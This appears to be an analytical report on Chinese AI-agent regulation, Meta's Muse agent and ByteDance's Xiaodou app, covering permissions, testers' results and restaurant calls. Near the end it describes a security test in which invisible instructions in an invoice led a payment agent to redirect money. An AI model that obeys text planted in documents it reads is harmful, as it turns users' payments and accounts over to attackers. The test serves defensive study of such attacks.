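The government encouraged agents long before it restricted their access to apps. The annual work report of 5 March 2026 called for smart devices and agents to spread faster, 环球网 reported. In May, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued joint Implementation Opinions on agents. According to 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*, the Opinions set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, list 19 uses to promote, and call for stricter or lighter controls depending on an agent's type and risk. MIIT's notice repeats word for word their definition of an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

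In June, China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, communicate and call tools. They are guidance standards, so companies need not follow them. But 經濟通 reported that the market regulator plans to make the rules on identity codes compulsory eventually, and that officials issued the first codes, more than 2,000, at a meeting in July. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped to draft the standards, so the company had a part in designing the authorised route for agents while its phone team was preparing to operate apps through their screens.

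| Date | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *智能体行为安全要求*, a standard on the security of agents' actions | China Software Industry Association | Voluntary |
| March 2026 | Government work report | Central government | Policy goal |
| May 2026 | Implementation Opinions on agents | Three central government departments | Policy guidance |
| June 2026 | Seven standards on connecting agents (GB/Z 185-2026) | National standards system | Guidance; identity codes may become compulsory |
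| September 2026 | Initiative on personal information | Cybersecurity association | Voluntary |
| 4 November 2026 | Convention on the development of agents | 20 companies and institutions | Voluntary |
| 6 November 2026 | Notice on agent terminal devices | MIIT | Administrative requirements, enforced through licences and app stores |

China has no general law on AI agents. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. A statute could therefore still address consent, which is now covered by a ministry's notice.

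### Consequences for a standalone agent with connectors

Some of these rules don't apply to a downloaded assistant such as Xiaodou. SAEP governs screen operation by the assistant built into the Nubia M153 and NaviX Ultra, so it doesn't cover a connector in an app. The network access tests are for devices with an agent already installed. But the notice's rules for app stores cover standalone agents. Their developers must submit compatibility results before a store lists the app, and show users which phones and operating systems they have tested it on. The ban on forced calls refers to agents in general, so it very probably applies to downloaded ones too.

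A connector fulfils the purpose of that ban almost automatically, because it cannot work without the other company's cooperation. If a pet shop joins Xiaodou and offers search and ordering, for example, it has consented to those two functions. The user consents by linking an account and then confirms each purchase. The shop may still have to sign an electronic declaration if regulators decide that an ordinary access agreement is not enough, but a company that has already built a connector would have little reason to object.

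The shop's consent to the connector would not extend to other methods. If the connector offered no coupons and the agent used an Android accessibility service to tap through the shop's app and look for one, it would need permission for that too. It is less clear whether the notice covers a browser on ByteDance's servers, since it refers to apps and the agent would be using a website.

The September initiative would favour asking the user to approve each service separately. A single button linking the user's mail, calendar and shops would be quicker, but it would be the kind of blanket authorisation the association opposes. The initiative would also call for Xiaodou to inform the user again if a shop that offered only search later added ordering.

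The larger difficulty is that the notice gives every app company a veto. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* reports that nearly 100 businesses, including Alipay and Ctrip, have agreed to work with STEPX Neo, an agent from the AI company StepFun, mostly for tickets, travel and local services. People in the industry expect such uses to open gradually, while WeChat's social data, Alipay's payments and bank accounts stay read-only or nearly closed. If so, Xiaodou could book a taxi long before it could compare headphones on Taobao.

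OhmyNews argues that the government is choosing a method of access rather than favouring particular companies. It points out that MIIT made WeChat stop blocking links to Taobao in 2021, and that a recent payment pledge bars companies from requiring customers to use their agent to access their payment service. But the consent rule, as reported, contains no test for when a refusal is unreasonable, and for now it mostly protects the companies that own the apps people already use. These include ByteDance, which can use the rule to keep Tencent's and Alibaba's agents out of Douyin.

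## Meta's Muse and ByteDance's reasons to hurry

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Ten days later it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app there, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Surges To Top Of U.S. App Store* (2026). By the end of the month, Chinese reporters were describing ByteDance's unreleased agent as a response to Muse. Insiders told Sina and Caixin that ByteDance sped up its work after Muse appeared. But Sina's insider dated the first tests of Spell to April, five months before Muse came out, so Muse was probably not the reason the project began.

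### Which accounts Muse can use, and on what terms

People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers, and uses a browser there, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The agent can therefore keep working after the user closes the app, and it doesn't need the system-level permission that ZTE gave the Doubao phone assistant.

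Muse can connect to Gmail, Apple and Google calendars, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, Instagram and Facebook Marketplace, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* also lists Ticketmaster, Spotify and Apple Health. IT之家's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人 AI 智能体研发，追赶 Meta Muse* says Muse can also read data from payment and smart-home apps with the user's permission. It can use the browser to fill in forms on other websites.

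Meta's examples are mostly household errands. Muse can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It can also negotiate a lower bill or a better price for a used car. It can pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe that creates a one-time card number to hide the real one.

Users choose which services to connect and, for email, whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. They can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They can also disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to forget particular facts.

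A second agent, called Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and checks anything Muse tries to do on the internet, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Muse needs approval to send an email or make a purchase, and it shows the user a log of what it has done and plans to do. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start to do so reflexively. For this reason, Muse carries out less sensitive tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them.

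These controls restrict Muse more than they restrict Meta. Meta may train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. It says it keeps the conversations away from its advertising systems. It also plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can technically access the data in the current version.

### Ten million downloads and ten million accounts

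The two best-known figures for Muse's uptake are almost the same size, but one counts downloads and the other counts accounts. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reported on 20 October that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million downloads by Americans in the app's first 40 days. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Caixin and Engadget both shortened this to 10 million users, but some of those people may never have come back after signing up.

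Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of users used Muse every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, which matches Sensor Tower's estimate of daily users on 16 October. Meta can count its own accounts, while Sensor Tower estimates use from samples and statistical models, so the match makes both figures more credible.

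| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, first 40 days | 10.2 million | Sensor Tower estimate |
| All downloads by 20 October | 10.9 million | Sensor Tower estimate |
| Accounts in the US and Canada | More than 10 million | Zuckerberg, 21 October |
| Daily users on 16 October | 2.5 million | Sensor Tower estimate |
| Share of users active each day | About 25% | Zuckerberg, 21 October |

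Muse reached 10 million US downloads within 40 days, and only 11 other apps had done so as quickly. ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million 40 days after launch, according to IT之家's *Meta AI 助手 Muse 上线 40 天美国下载量破千万，仅 11 款应用曾达成该纪录*. But Meta promoted Muse inside apps that 3.6 billion people use every day, and spent 39% of its October advertising budget on Muse. Retention is a better sign that people found the agent useful. Sensor Tower found that 23% of American users were still using Muse after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rival AI apps.

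Investors reacted to Muse before most of these figures were available. Meta's shares rose 11% on 21 September, after Muse reached the top of both American app stores. The first report of a rush at ByteDance came a week later.

### Did Muse prompt Spell?

Sina's insider said the first tests took place in April, and Caixin, which had its own source inside ByteDance, reported that the project began that month. Even if both are wrong by a few months and the project began in July, it would still have started before Muse's release.

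In May 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Meta was training an agent codenamed Hatch and hoped to finish testing it internally by the end of June. If Spell began in the summer, after that report, ByteDance could have been reacting to Meta, but that is much less likely if Spell began in April.

People close to a similar project at Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, gave a similar account. They told Sina Technology in October that Ant had started preparing its assistant LingGuang for this role about six months earlier, which would also put the start in about April, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants accelerate development of personal AI agents*. The two Chinese companies may well have had the same idea that spring. OpenClaw, an agent owned by OpenAI that can operate several tools with little supervision, had inspired Hatch and could have influenced them too. But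 no source connects it to Spell, and ByteDance already had the phone assistant to build on. Both April dates rest on unnamed sources, and both companies benefit from appearing not to have copied Meta.

The evidence for a faster release is better. Sina's insider said ByteDance was speeding up because of the attention Muse and Instinct were getting, and Caixin's insider separately confirmed the extra work before the National Day holiday. The timing also fits, but Sina's insider had said that the Doubao phone's release was one reason ByteDance had held Spell back. The phone launched on 14 September, six days after Muse, so the project might have sped up that month anyway. Competition explains better than the phone's launch why staff had to work through a holiday to meet a deadline.

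Instinct's part in this is harder to assess because the September reports included little about this personal assistant beyond its popularity abroad. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* lists OpenAI's Dots, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Spark as Muse's competitors, but not Instinct. The later reports on ByteDance's plans also compare its agent with Muse.

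Muse may have affected what ByteDance built as well as when it released it. 大厂日爆 described the holiday job as rebuilding a product to compete with Muse, and two days later Dujia reported a standalone app. ByteDance may have changed the form of the agent it was already testing to be closer to Meta's, but no source describes the April version well enough to show how much changed.

ByteDance risked a Chinese competitor offering something similar to Muse first. Muse was not a direct threat to Doubao, since it was available only in the United States and Canada, and China blocks Meta's main apps. Tencent released LightVela, a cloud assistant that people reach through WeChat, in late September, although it was still a trial for developers in October, according to IT之家. By 11 October, Ant was testing LingGuang 2.0 on a small scale and planned a full release that month. Alibaba entered the market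 with Qwen Go! that autumn. OpenAI released Dots on 30 September, according to Caixin, but only to customers on expensive plans.

ByteDance had another reason to move quickly if personal agents become more useful as more people and businesses join. Zuckerberg expects this of Muse and gave it as part of his reason for not charging everyone from the start, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. For example, a customer's agent could arrange a delivery with a shop's agent. But nobody has yet shown that the effect is strong, and agents that work through ordinary websites and connectors don't need the other side to use the same product.

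### Computing costs, subscriptions and shopping

A personal agent is expensive to run because it does much more work than a chatbot. The average user visited Doubao 72 times in September. Suppose each visit takes one reply from the model, as does each step of an agent's errand. One 20-step errand a day would then add 600 replies a month, more than eight times as many as the visits. Checking mail and calendars in the background would add more, even on days when the user asked for nothing.

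Zuckerberg said that computing capacity was the biggest constraint on releasing Muse in other countries, according to The Daily Upside. He wants to make Muse more than 10 times as cost-efficient within a year. Doubao has about 40 times as many monthly users as Muse has accounts, so ByteDance's computing costs could rise very quickly if it gave them all a similar agent at once. This is a good reason to begin with a small, invitation-only app, although ByteDance hasn't said it is why it did so.

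Doubao's computing costs were rising before Xiaodou appeared, and in June 2026 ByteDance launched paid tiers of the chatbot. Subscriptions suit a product whose costs depend on use, because the heaviest users can pay for the computing they use. Meta's Muse has a free allowance and no advertising, and Meta charges $20 or $100 a month for heavier use. A personal agent would give Doubao's users a clearer reason to pay, since it can save them more effort than a quick answer does.

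The other likely source of income is shopping, which Zuckerberg called the most common use of Muse. He said businesses would pay Meta a fee on sales the agent arranges. If the fee were 2%, Meta would earn $4 on a $200 purchase, and five such purchases a month would bring in as much as the cheaper subscription. Estimates of how large the business could become vary widely. The Daily Upside cites a Deutsche Bank forecast that puts Muse's 2030 revenue anywhere from $2.4 billion to $36 billion.

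ByteDance is in some ways better placed than Meta to make money from an agent's purchases. It already sells goods through Douyin, where its agent needs no other company's permission. Meta relies more on partners. Shopify is helping it offer purchases through Muse, but Amazon has blocked Muse from its shopping site, citing concerns about login details and account data, dpa-AFX reported. Alibaba's apps imposed similar restrictions on the Doubao phone.

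But an agent that can buy easily only on Douyin has less to offer people who shop elsewhere. It also gives ByteDance a conflict of interest. If headphones cost 20 yuan less on Taobao, the user wants to know, but ByteDance earns more if the agent recommends Douyin. Meta has said it will charge businesses for sales through Muse, so it could face the same conflict if some shops pay a fee and others do not.

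ByteDance had begun to concentrate its agent work under the Doubao name before Muse came out. In August it merged the teams behind Coze, its platform for building agents, and Trae, its AI coding tool, into Doubao. This brought people who knew how to build agents that use tools and complete long tasks closer to the company's largest AI audience. The merger may have had more to do with Doubao Work, which launched the same month, than with Spell.

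### Zhang Yiming's forecast and the $70 billion

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's cofounder, told staff at the meeting Bloomberg reported on 11 November that the company could compete with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI but would not match them until at least 2029 or 2030. One of his main concerns was data. ByteDance's dataset for pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) its Seed models was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading American companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節新AI代理…像Meta Muse乘勝追擊 鞏固影片生成優勢*.

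"Several" orders of magnitude would mean a gap of at least a hundredfold. That is surprisingly large for a company whose Seed2.1 Pro had scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the MobileWorld phone tests. Zhang may have meant only certain kinds of data, or the phrase may have become stronger as it passed from employees to Bloomberg and then into Chinese. unwire.hk, retelling the same report, wrote only that the data was behind that of some leading rivals.

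Zhang also warned against relying on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can improve a weaker model quickly, but Zhang wanted ByteDance to do its own long-term research. He had taken a firmer line in August, when he told the Seed team to avoid distillation and accept "long-termism and delayed gratification", according to a report in the state-backed newspaper The Paper, cited in Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, reported that Zhang would keep to this even if ByteDance's models fell behind those of other Chinese companies.

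His caution has a political side as well as a scientific one. American officials and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy proprietary models, and the US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions. ByteDance has more to lose than most Chinese AI companies because of its business abroad. The position was previously known only from leaks, but on 5 December Zhu Wenjia, who helps lead the later stages of training ByteDance's models, said publicly that developers who take short cuts now may never get close to the upper limit of intelligence, STAR Market Daily reported.

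Accounts of the meeting also disagree about the period of a planned investment of up to $70 billion. City News Service reported that it would be spread over three years, while IT之家 gave no period. The three years probably came from another part of Bloomberg's report, because 聯合新聞網 wrote that ByteDance hopes to narrow the gap with American laboratories in about three years.

Whether the $70 billion covers one year or three matters for judging how hard ByteDance is trying to catch up. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026. ByteDance's figure is about half that if it covers one year, but if it covers three, it comes to about $23 billion a year, or a sixth of Meta's budget. These accounts don't show which period is correct, so the figure can't support a claim about ByteDance's annual spending. It is also far too large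 to be the budget for a personal agent alone.

### How good does the model have to be?

Muse's early success suggests that ByteDance can launch a competitive personal agent without waiting for the world's best model. Waiting would delay the launch until at least 2029. Muse launched on the Muse Spark family of models, whose latest version, 1.3, had come out six days earlier. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called that version "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta didn't release Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg describes as its first frontier model, until October, when Muse had already been at the top of the app charts for weeks.

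Even the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives the scores as 56 and 58. So Meta attracted millions of users without the highest-scoring model. Its free allowance, advertising and access to people's existing accounts probably mattered more than the model's ability. But downloads and retention do not measure how many errands Muse completed correctly, and a better model might have completed more.

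Data and services are not enough either. Google runs Gmail and Google Calendar, and Apple controls the iPhone, yet both companies' assistants still lacked many of Muse's abilities in October, according to The Daily Upside. Something other than a lack of data must have held them back, such as caution about letting an assistant act or slow product development.

How much the model matters depends on the task. Almost any recent model can do the arithmetic for reordering cat food, so a connector to the right shop matters more than a better model. Planning a family trip requires the agent to weigh many conflicting wishes and notice when an early choice has ruined a later one. This takes many steps, so even a small difference in accuracy between models affects the result.

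Training a model for a particular job can make up for some of the difference. Alibaba's specialised Qwen-UI-Agent beat general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on phone tasks, and ByteDance has worked on the same problem since UI-TARS. The company is weaker in general language models. It was behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and its best-known AI success was the video generator Seedance, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). Generating video is little help to an agent with tasks such as booking a holiday.

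ByteDance can therefore launch a useful agent for short errands years before it reaches the parity Zhang described. For those errands, Tencent's and Alibaba's refusals are a bigger obstacle than the quality of ByteDance's models. Users who want an agent to handle long tasks or decide for itself when to interrupt them will notice the weaker model sooner.

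## Xiaodou, the app released in November 2026

ByteDance opened Xiaodou to outsiders on Tuesday 24 November 2026, eleven weeks after Meta released Muse. Four Chinese outlets had published tests of it by the end of that week. The app identified the old voucher a tester meant from a vague question and sorted two dozen videos into a spreadsheet. It also followed up with one tester about a project he had already finished, and restaurants hung up on its calls.

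### Is Xiaodou Spell?

ByteDance has not publicly linked Xiaodou to Spell. The evidence for the link is September reports, such as TechNode's, that tied the name Xiaodou to Spell, and the release of a matching app under that name eight weeks later.

ByteDance describes Xiaodou as an "exploratory product" in the field of personal agents, according to 北京日报 and *豆包正式发布个人AI助理产品“小豆”* (2026), from the business news service Blue Whale News (蓝鲸新闻). Sina's insider, in the account that 經濟通 relayed, used almost the same words for the version that staff began testing in April. This is a small clue that the two may be connected, but companies often call unfinished products exploratory, so the match could be a coincidence.

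Neither the launch material nor the tests describe Xiaodou operating other companies' apps through their screens, as the phone assistant did. An ordinary downloaded app would struggle to do this, so its absence is weak evidence against the link. But without it, users can't see much of the phone assistant in Xiaodou.

Xiaodou is most safely described as the product of the Spell project, though nobody outside ByteDance knows how much of the April version remains in it.

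### Invitation codes and prices

The iPhone version appeared in Apple's App Store on 23 November, the day before the announcement. There is also an Android version, but owners of Huawei phones that run HarmonyOS could only use Xiaodou through a compatibility app called Zhuoyitong, according to *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026). The technology publisher 科技狐 ("Tech Fox") tested the app for this article, which ran on 凤凰网科技 on 28 November.

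Each new user gets one invitation code to pass on, which lets ByteDance control how fast the test grows. If the company gave out 10,000 codes and every user immediately passed one on, each round would add another 10,000 people, and the app would have 110,000 users after ten rounds. With two codes per user, it would have more than 20 million. Codes were so scarce in the first week that people resold them, and someone built a website to watch for new ones. The one-code rule would make codes scarce even if interest were moderate, so the scarcity doesn't necessarily mean demand was strong.

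Invited users receive some free credits, and the App Store already lists three paid tiers. 站长之家 gives the prices for subscriptions that renew automatically.

| Tier | Per month | Per year | Saving on the yearly plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | – |
| Standard | 68 yuan | 688 yuan | 128 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan | 352 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan | 912 yuan |

Xiaodou's standard tier costs roughly $10 a month and its premium tier roughly $70, compared with $20 and $100 for Muse's two paid tiers. The published price list omits the number of tasks each tier covers, so it is hard to say whether Xiaodou is better value. The premium price is high for an app that ByteDance calls exploratory.

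### A separate app, despite Caixin's summary

Most launch reports describe Xiaodou as a separate app, but the summary line of Caixin's *字节跳动推出个人AI智能体“小豆”* (2026) places it in "the main Doubao app" (豆包主端) and contrasts it with Tencent's personal agent, which is built into WeChat.

Xiaodou has its own listing in the App Store, and testers installed it and entered their codes there. Caixin's summary is therefore wrong about the product as released.

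Caixin's mistake probably came from a statement about ByteDance's plans. At 11:26 on launch day, 蓝鲸新闻 reported the Doubao team's statement that Xiaodou's abilities would gradually become available in "the main Doubao app". Caixin used the same term 57 minutes later. An editor who shortened the statement and dropped the future tense would have produced Caixin's line.

ByteDance's announcement included no timetable for opening the app to everyone or for transferring particular features, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

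The shopping section that some Doubao users found on launch day sits in the chatbot's side menu, beside scheduled tasks and plug-ins. IT之家 reported that it opens a small version of Douyin's shop, where people can buy goods, restaurant deals and event tickets and ask for refunds. Nothing connects this section to Xiaodou's team, but a version of Xiaodou inside Doubao could use the section to place orders, so ByteDance would not have to build another checkout.

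### What the app looks like

Xiaodou has four pages. The first is an ordinary chat. The second, "Guess what you want", offers articles, videos and suggestions the user hasn't asked for. "Following up for you" lists continuing tasks, and "About you" shows what the app has remembered and which accounts it can read. 凤凰网科技, which published its tester's results on 25 November, found the design very close to Muse's. That fits 大厂日爆's story that ByteDance rebuilt a product over the holiday to compete with Muse, although two companies could also have designed these four pages independently.

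科技狐 found that an animated Doubao character floats above the chat and moves differently depending on the task. City News Service was therefore right about animated avatars, although its claim had looked like a confusion with Muse. It may have had a real source, or it may have been lucky, since Doubao already had a character that ByteDance could easily animate.

The longer-term tasks are more ambitious than reminders. In ByteDance's demonstration video, a user wants to lose 8 kilograms in three months, and Xiaodou turns this into a daily calorie record and prompts to walk more. Ready-made tasks include watching for concert tickets, new government policies and changes in a share price. For tickets, Xiaodou is supposed to keep checking and send a message only when they go on sale, rather than remind the user to look.

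### Memory, connected accounts and plug-ins

When a new user signs in with a Doubao account, Xiaodou already has some information about them. ifanr's *实测小豆* (2026), a test by a Chinese technology site, describes a memory page that resembled a personnel file. The page listed the tester's work writing commercial copy, habit of trying out AI products, preference for code that fitted in a single file, and a recent experiment in simulating cloth. Some statements about the tester's job were inaccurate, but users can correct the memory by telling the app what is wrong.

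Xiaodou also learns about the user from connected accounts and the phone itself, depending on the device and what the user allows.

| Source | What testers and launch reports list |
|---|---|
| ByteDance's services | Doubao, Doubao Work, Douyin, Feishu |
| The phone | Contacts, call records, text messages, calendar, location, health data |
| Other companies | Amap (maps and taxis), Wind (financial data), Ziroom (flat rentals), Baidu Netdisk (file storage) |
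| Further plug-ins | Flight and rail services, WeCom, DingTalk, Tencent Docs, Notion, GitHub |

Xiaodou works with Alibaba's Amap and DingTalk, an office app, and with Tencent's WeCom and Tencent Docs, although these two groups had most often refused the phone assistant. This is probably because a plug-in does only what the other company permits. Office software also loses less than a shop does when an agent uses it, because it earns more from subscriptions than from advertisements. Alternatively, ByteDance may have used interfaces open to any developer, without negotiating.

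These lists don't include Taobao, JD.com or WeChat's chats, which are the services people in China would most want a personal agent to use.

Xiaodou is not connected to all of ByteDance's own products either. It told 凤凰网科技's tester that it had no access to his history in the short-drama app Hongguo, the novel app Fanqie, the news app Toutiao or ByteDance's video-editing and image tools. Agents can be wrong about their own abilities, but there is little reason to think Xiaodou understated its access here.

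### How an unprompted message comes about

The same tester gave the best account of Xiaodou working in the background. Soon after he connected his Feishu work account, the app sent him a message about a research project on AI video that he had never mentioned to it. According to the message, five important images were still missing. It also listed the original posts nobody had found, the screenshots nobody had downloaded and the old links that needed checking.

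He asked how it knew. Xiaodou said that connecting the account had started a routine background check. It had looked through recent files in his Feishu storage, found a document and a table for the project, and written the reminder from the status of each item. It also showed him what it said were the commands it had used.

Language models can invent explanations of their own behaviour, so the explanation alone proves little. The details in the message are better evidence, because Xiaodou could hardly have known about the five images without reading the files.

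The project was finished, though. The tester just hadn't updated the document.

### The tests

All four tests were short and informal. The testers were technology journalists with more data in Doubao and Feishu than most people have. They chose their own tasks and mostly tried each one once. The table leaves out the phone calls. Wallstreetcn, a financial news site, did the second and third tests, which 聯合新聞網 summarised.

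| Tester | Task | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网科技 | Put recently watched or saved Douyin videos into a Feishu table, and summarise research notes | A table of 24 videos and a summary file in under 20 minutes | No count of errors |
| Wallstreetcn | Put Nvidia's share prices for the last two trading days into an Excel file | Made the file after the tester connected Wind | A small, clearly defined job |
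| Wallstreetcn | Check whether "that voucher" bought on Douyin had become cheaper | Found the order and reported no price cut | Douyin only |
| 凤凰网科技 | Review the tester's Douyin account | Compared 16 posts by likes, saves, comments and shares | Could not see how many people had watched |
| ifanr | Watch the price of a product on Douyin | Asked for the model and target price, then began watching | No price alert reported |
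| ifanr | Manage sleep and exercise | Set bedtimes, three workouts a week and a report every Monday | The tester published before the first Monday |
| 科技狐 | None: the app acted unprompted | Noticed a bad night's sleep and offered a bedtime reminder | Needed health data from an Apple Watch |
| 科技狐 | None: the app acted unprompted | Noticed from a text message that the tester had not collected a parcel | The reminder came the day after the missed collection |

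The voucher task is the most impressive of these. The tester named neither the shop nor the product, so Xiaodou had to work out that "that voucher" referred to a past purchase, search the Douyin orders, and pick out a 500-yuan voucher the tester had bought for 400. Then it had to look up the current price and compare it with what the tester had paid. A personal agent makes sense for small jobs like this, which a person could do in a couple of minutes but many people wouldn't bother with.

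The video table saved more work. Copying the link, author, title and figures for 24 videos by hand might take half an hour, and the tester could do something else while Xiaodou did it. But someone still has to check the entries, because a table like this is only useful if they are right.

None of these tests involved a purchase like the one in ByteDance's cat food demonstration. Finding an order and comparing prices are useful steps towards a purchase, but they don't show that the app can buy the right item and have it sent to the right address without trouble.

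### Strong where ByteDance has the data

The tests that went best were mostly inside ByteDance's own services, Douyin and Feishu. Xiaodou quickly runs into limits outside them. For example, 科技狐 wanted to know when a computer mouse became cheaper, but Xiaodou can track prices only in Douyin's shop.

Ownership is only part of the explanation. The spreadsheet came from Wind, the sleep reminder from Apple's health data and the parcel reminder from ordinary text messages. In each case, as with the Douyin orders, the app could read a clear record through a link the user had approved. Even on Douyin, which ByteDance owns, the agent could see the likes on a post but not the number of views, the share of people who watched to the end or where the viewers came from.

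This made the account review rather shallow. An agent that has only the like count can't tell whether a post got 1,000 likes from 10,000 views, which is very good, or from 1,000,000, which is bad. 凤凰网科技's tester, who makes videos himself, found the advice too general to use in production. He was happier when Xiaodou detected that he had watched more than 20 videos about a Douyin contest and had not posted for seven weeks. It gave him the contest's rules and deadline and suggested two videos he could make for it.

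### Weak at telling what is still true

Xiaodou sent a useless reminder about five images missing from the video project. It had correctly read in the project's document that the images were missing, but the document did not record that the tester no longer needed them.

This problem gets worse as the agent reads more. Suppose someone's Feishu storage contains 20 projects with unfinished items, and only five are still active. An agent that sends a reminder about each project will be wrong three times out of four, even if it reads every file correctly. Most people's files are probably like this. The tester's files contained finished projects, topics he had dropped halfway and ideas that had interested him for a day or two.

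The successful reminders were easier to get right. A watch had measured the tester's sleep the night before, and a text message about a parcel is rarely relevant for more than a few days. The app could look up the voucher's price at that moment. Judging whether a person still intends to do something is much harder, because people seldom write down that they have given up.

Xiaodou had a similar problem with the testers' interests. It kept giving 凤凰网科技's tester advice about job interviews and careers because he had a Douyin account on that subject, although the account was only part of his work. 科技狐's tester, by contrast, was amazed by how well the app knew him. It recommended add-ons for a truck-driving game that he had occasionally seen on Douyin but mostly followed on another site, Bilibili. In both cases, the app seems to have guessed a great deal from a little Douyin activity.

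The evidence for this weakness is thin, since only one tester reported a clearly outdated reminder. But it is consistent with *ProAgentBench*, where models scored low on identifying what users intend, and there is no obvious reason why an app released a day earlier would have solved that problem.

Xiaodou suggested that the tester mark finished work and regularly clear out old memories. This would help, but it would also give him a new chore. He asked why he should need a system for managing the assistant that was supposed to manage his work.

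He already had trouble finding what Xiaodou had done. It can run several jobs in the background while the user talks to it about something else, but it delivers the results in the same chat. A finished table may appear in the middle of another conversation and then scroll out of sight. The task page, which should solve this, left out some of what he had asked for.

### Phone calls that restaurants don't want

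Xiaodou can also call a business for the user. The user names a business or describes the errand, and Xiaodou finds and checks the number. The call comes from ByteDance's system, not the user's phone, and the app keeps a recording and a transcript.

ByteDance has heavily restricted the calls Xiaodou can make. According to ifanr, it can call about restaurant tables, parcels, repairs, cleaning and travel bookings, but users cannot enter a number themselves. 北京日报 adds that it cannot call private or foreign numbers. These limits are sensible, since Xiaodou could otherwise be used to pester people, but they can also be frustrating. When 凤凰网科技's tester asked it to find out the price of adult swimming lessons, Xiaodou refused because course enquiries are outside the permitted categories.

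| Tester | Call | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ifanr | Ask a restaurant for a table for two or three at six that evening | In 54 seconds, learned that no booking was necessary |
| 凤凰网科技 | Ask a restaurant whether it takes bookings for two | Staff hung up while Xiaodou was confirming the restaurant's name |
| 科技狐 | Ask a restaurant about booking and whether a group discount was valid | Staff hung up when they realised the caller was an AI |
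| 科技狐 | Ask a second restaurant | Someone answered but said nothing |

One of the four calls succeeded, but four calls are too few to estimate how often the feature works. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 81%.

The failed calls apparently ended too early for Xiaodou to have misunderstood anyone. It opens by saying that Doubao is calling, that an AI is generating the words and that it is recording the call. This is honest, but it sounds like the start of a sales call. ByteDance could probably get more answers by hiding that the caller is an AI, but that would deceive the people who answered.

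凤凰网科技 asks why restaurants should take these calls. If a user has Xiaodou call ten restaurants about a table and then picks one, and each call lasts as long as ifanr's, the other nine spend about eight minutes in total on a customer who never comes. If only 1% of Doubao's users did this once a month, restaurants would receive 42 million calls a month, and it would be quite reasonable for them to hang up.

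A direct link to a restaurant's booking system would fix this where better speech won't, because answering an agent would take the staff no effort. Meta seems to have had similar difficulties. 凤凰网科技 cites a Reuters report from September that Meta had tested using human workers for some of Muse's calls.

### Since the release

Neither ByteDance nor a research firm had published user numbers for Xiaodou by early December. The app was still invitation-only when 科技狐 published its test on 28 November, and there were no reports of major changes to it. QuestMobile's September figures for Doubao don't indicate how many people use Xiaodou, because Doubao is a different app that anyone can use.

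聯合新聞網 reported that, according to someone close to Ant Group, the team behind LingGuang already regards Xiaodou as a potential rival. LingGuang's second version came out at the end of October. Alibaba's Qwen Go! has a head start of about six weeks on Xiaodou and can handle insurance claims and request a refund when the price of a purchase falls. LingGuang and Qwen Go! can both draw on their owners' large shopping or payment businesses, as Xiaodou draws on Douyin.

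## A payment agent misled by an invoice, and other risks of wide access

In December 2026, Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm Cloudsine, told CNA how an AI agent had paid the wrong person in his team's tests, which used a simulated bank. To pay an invoice, such an agent reads the payee's name, the account number and the amount, checks that the payment looks legitimate, and sends it. Heng's team added instructions to the invoice in white text that people could not see. The agent followed them and redirected the money.

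CNA says the system is not especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. The article does not name the model or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

### Why the agent obeyed the invoice

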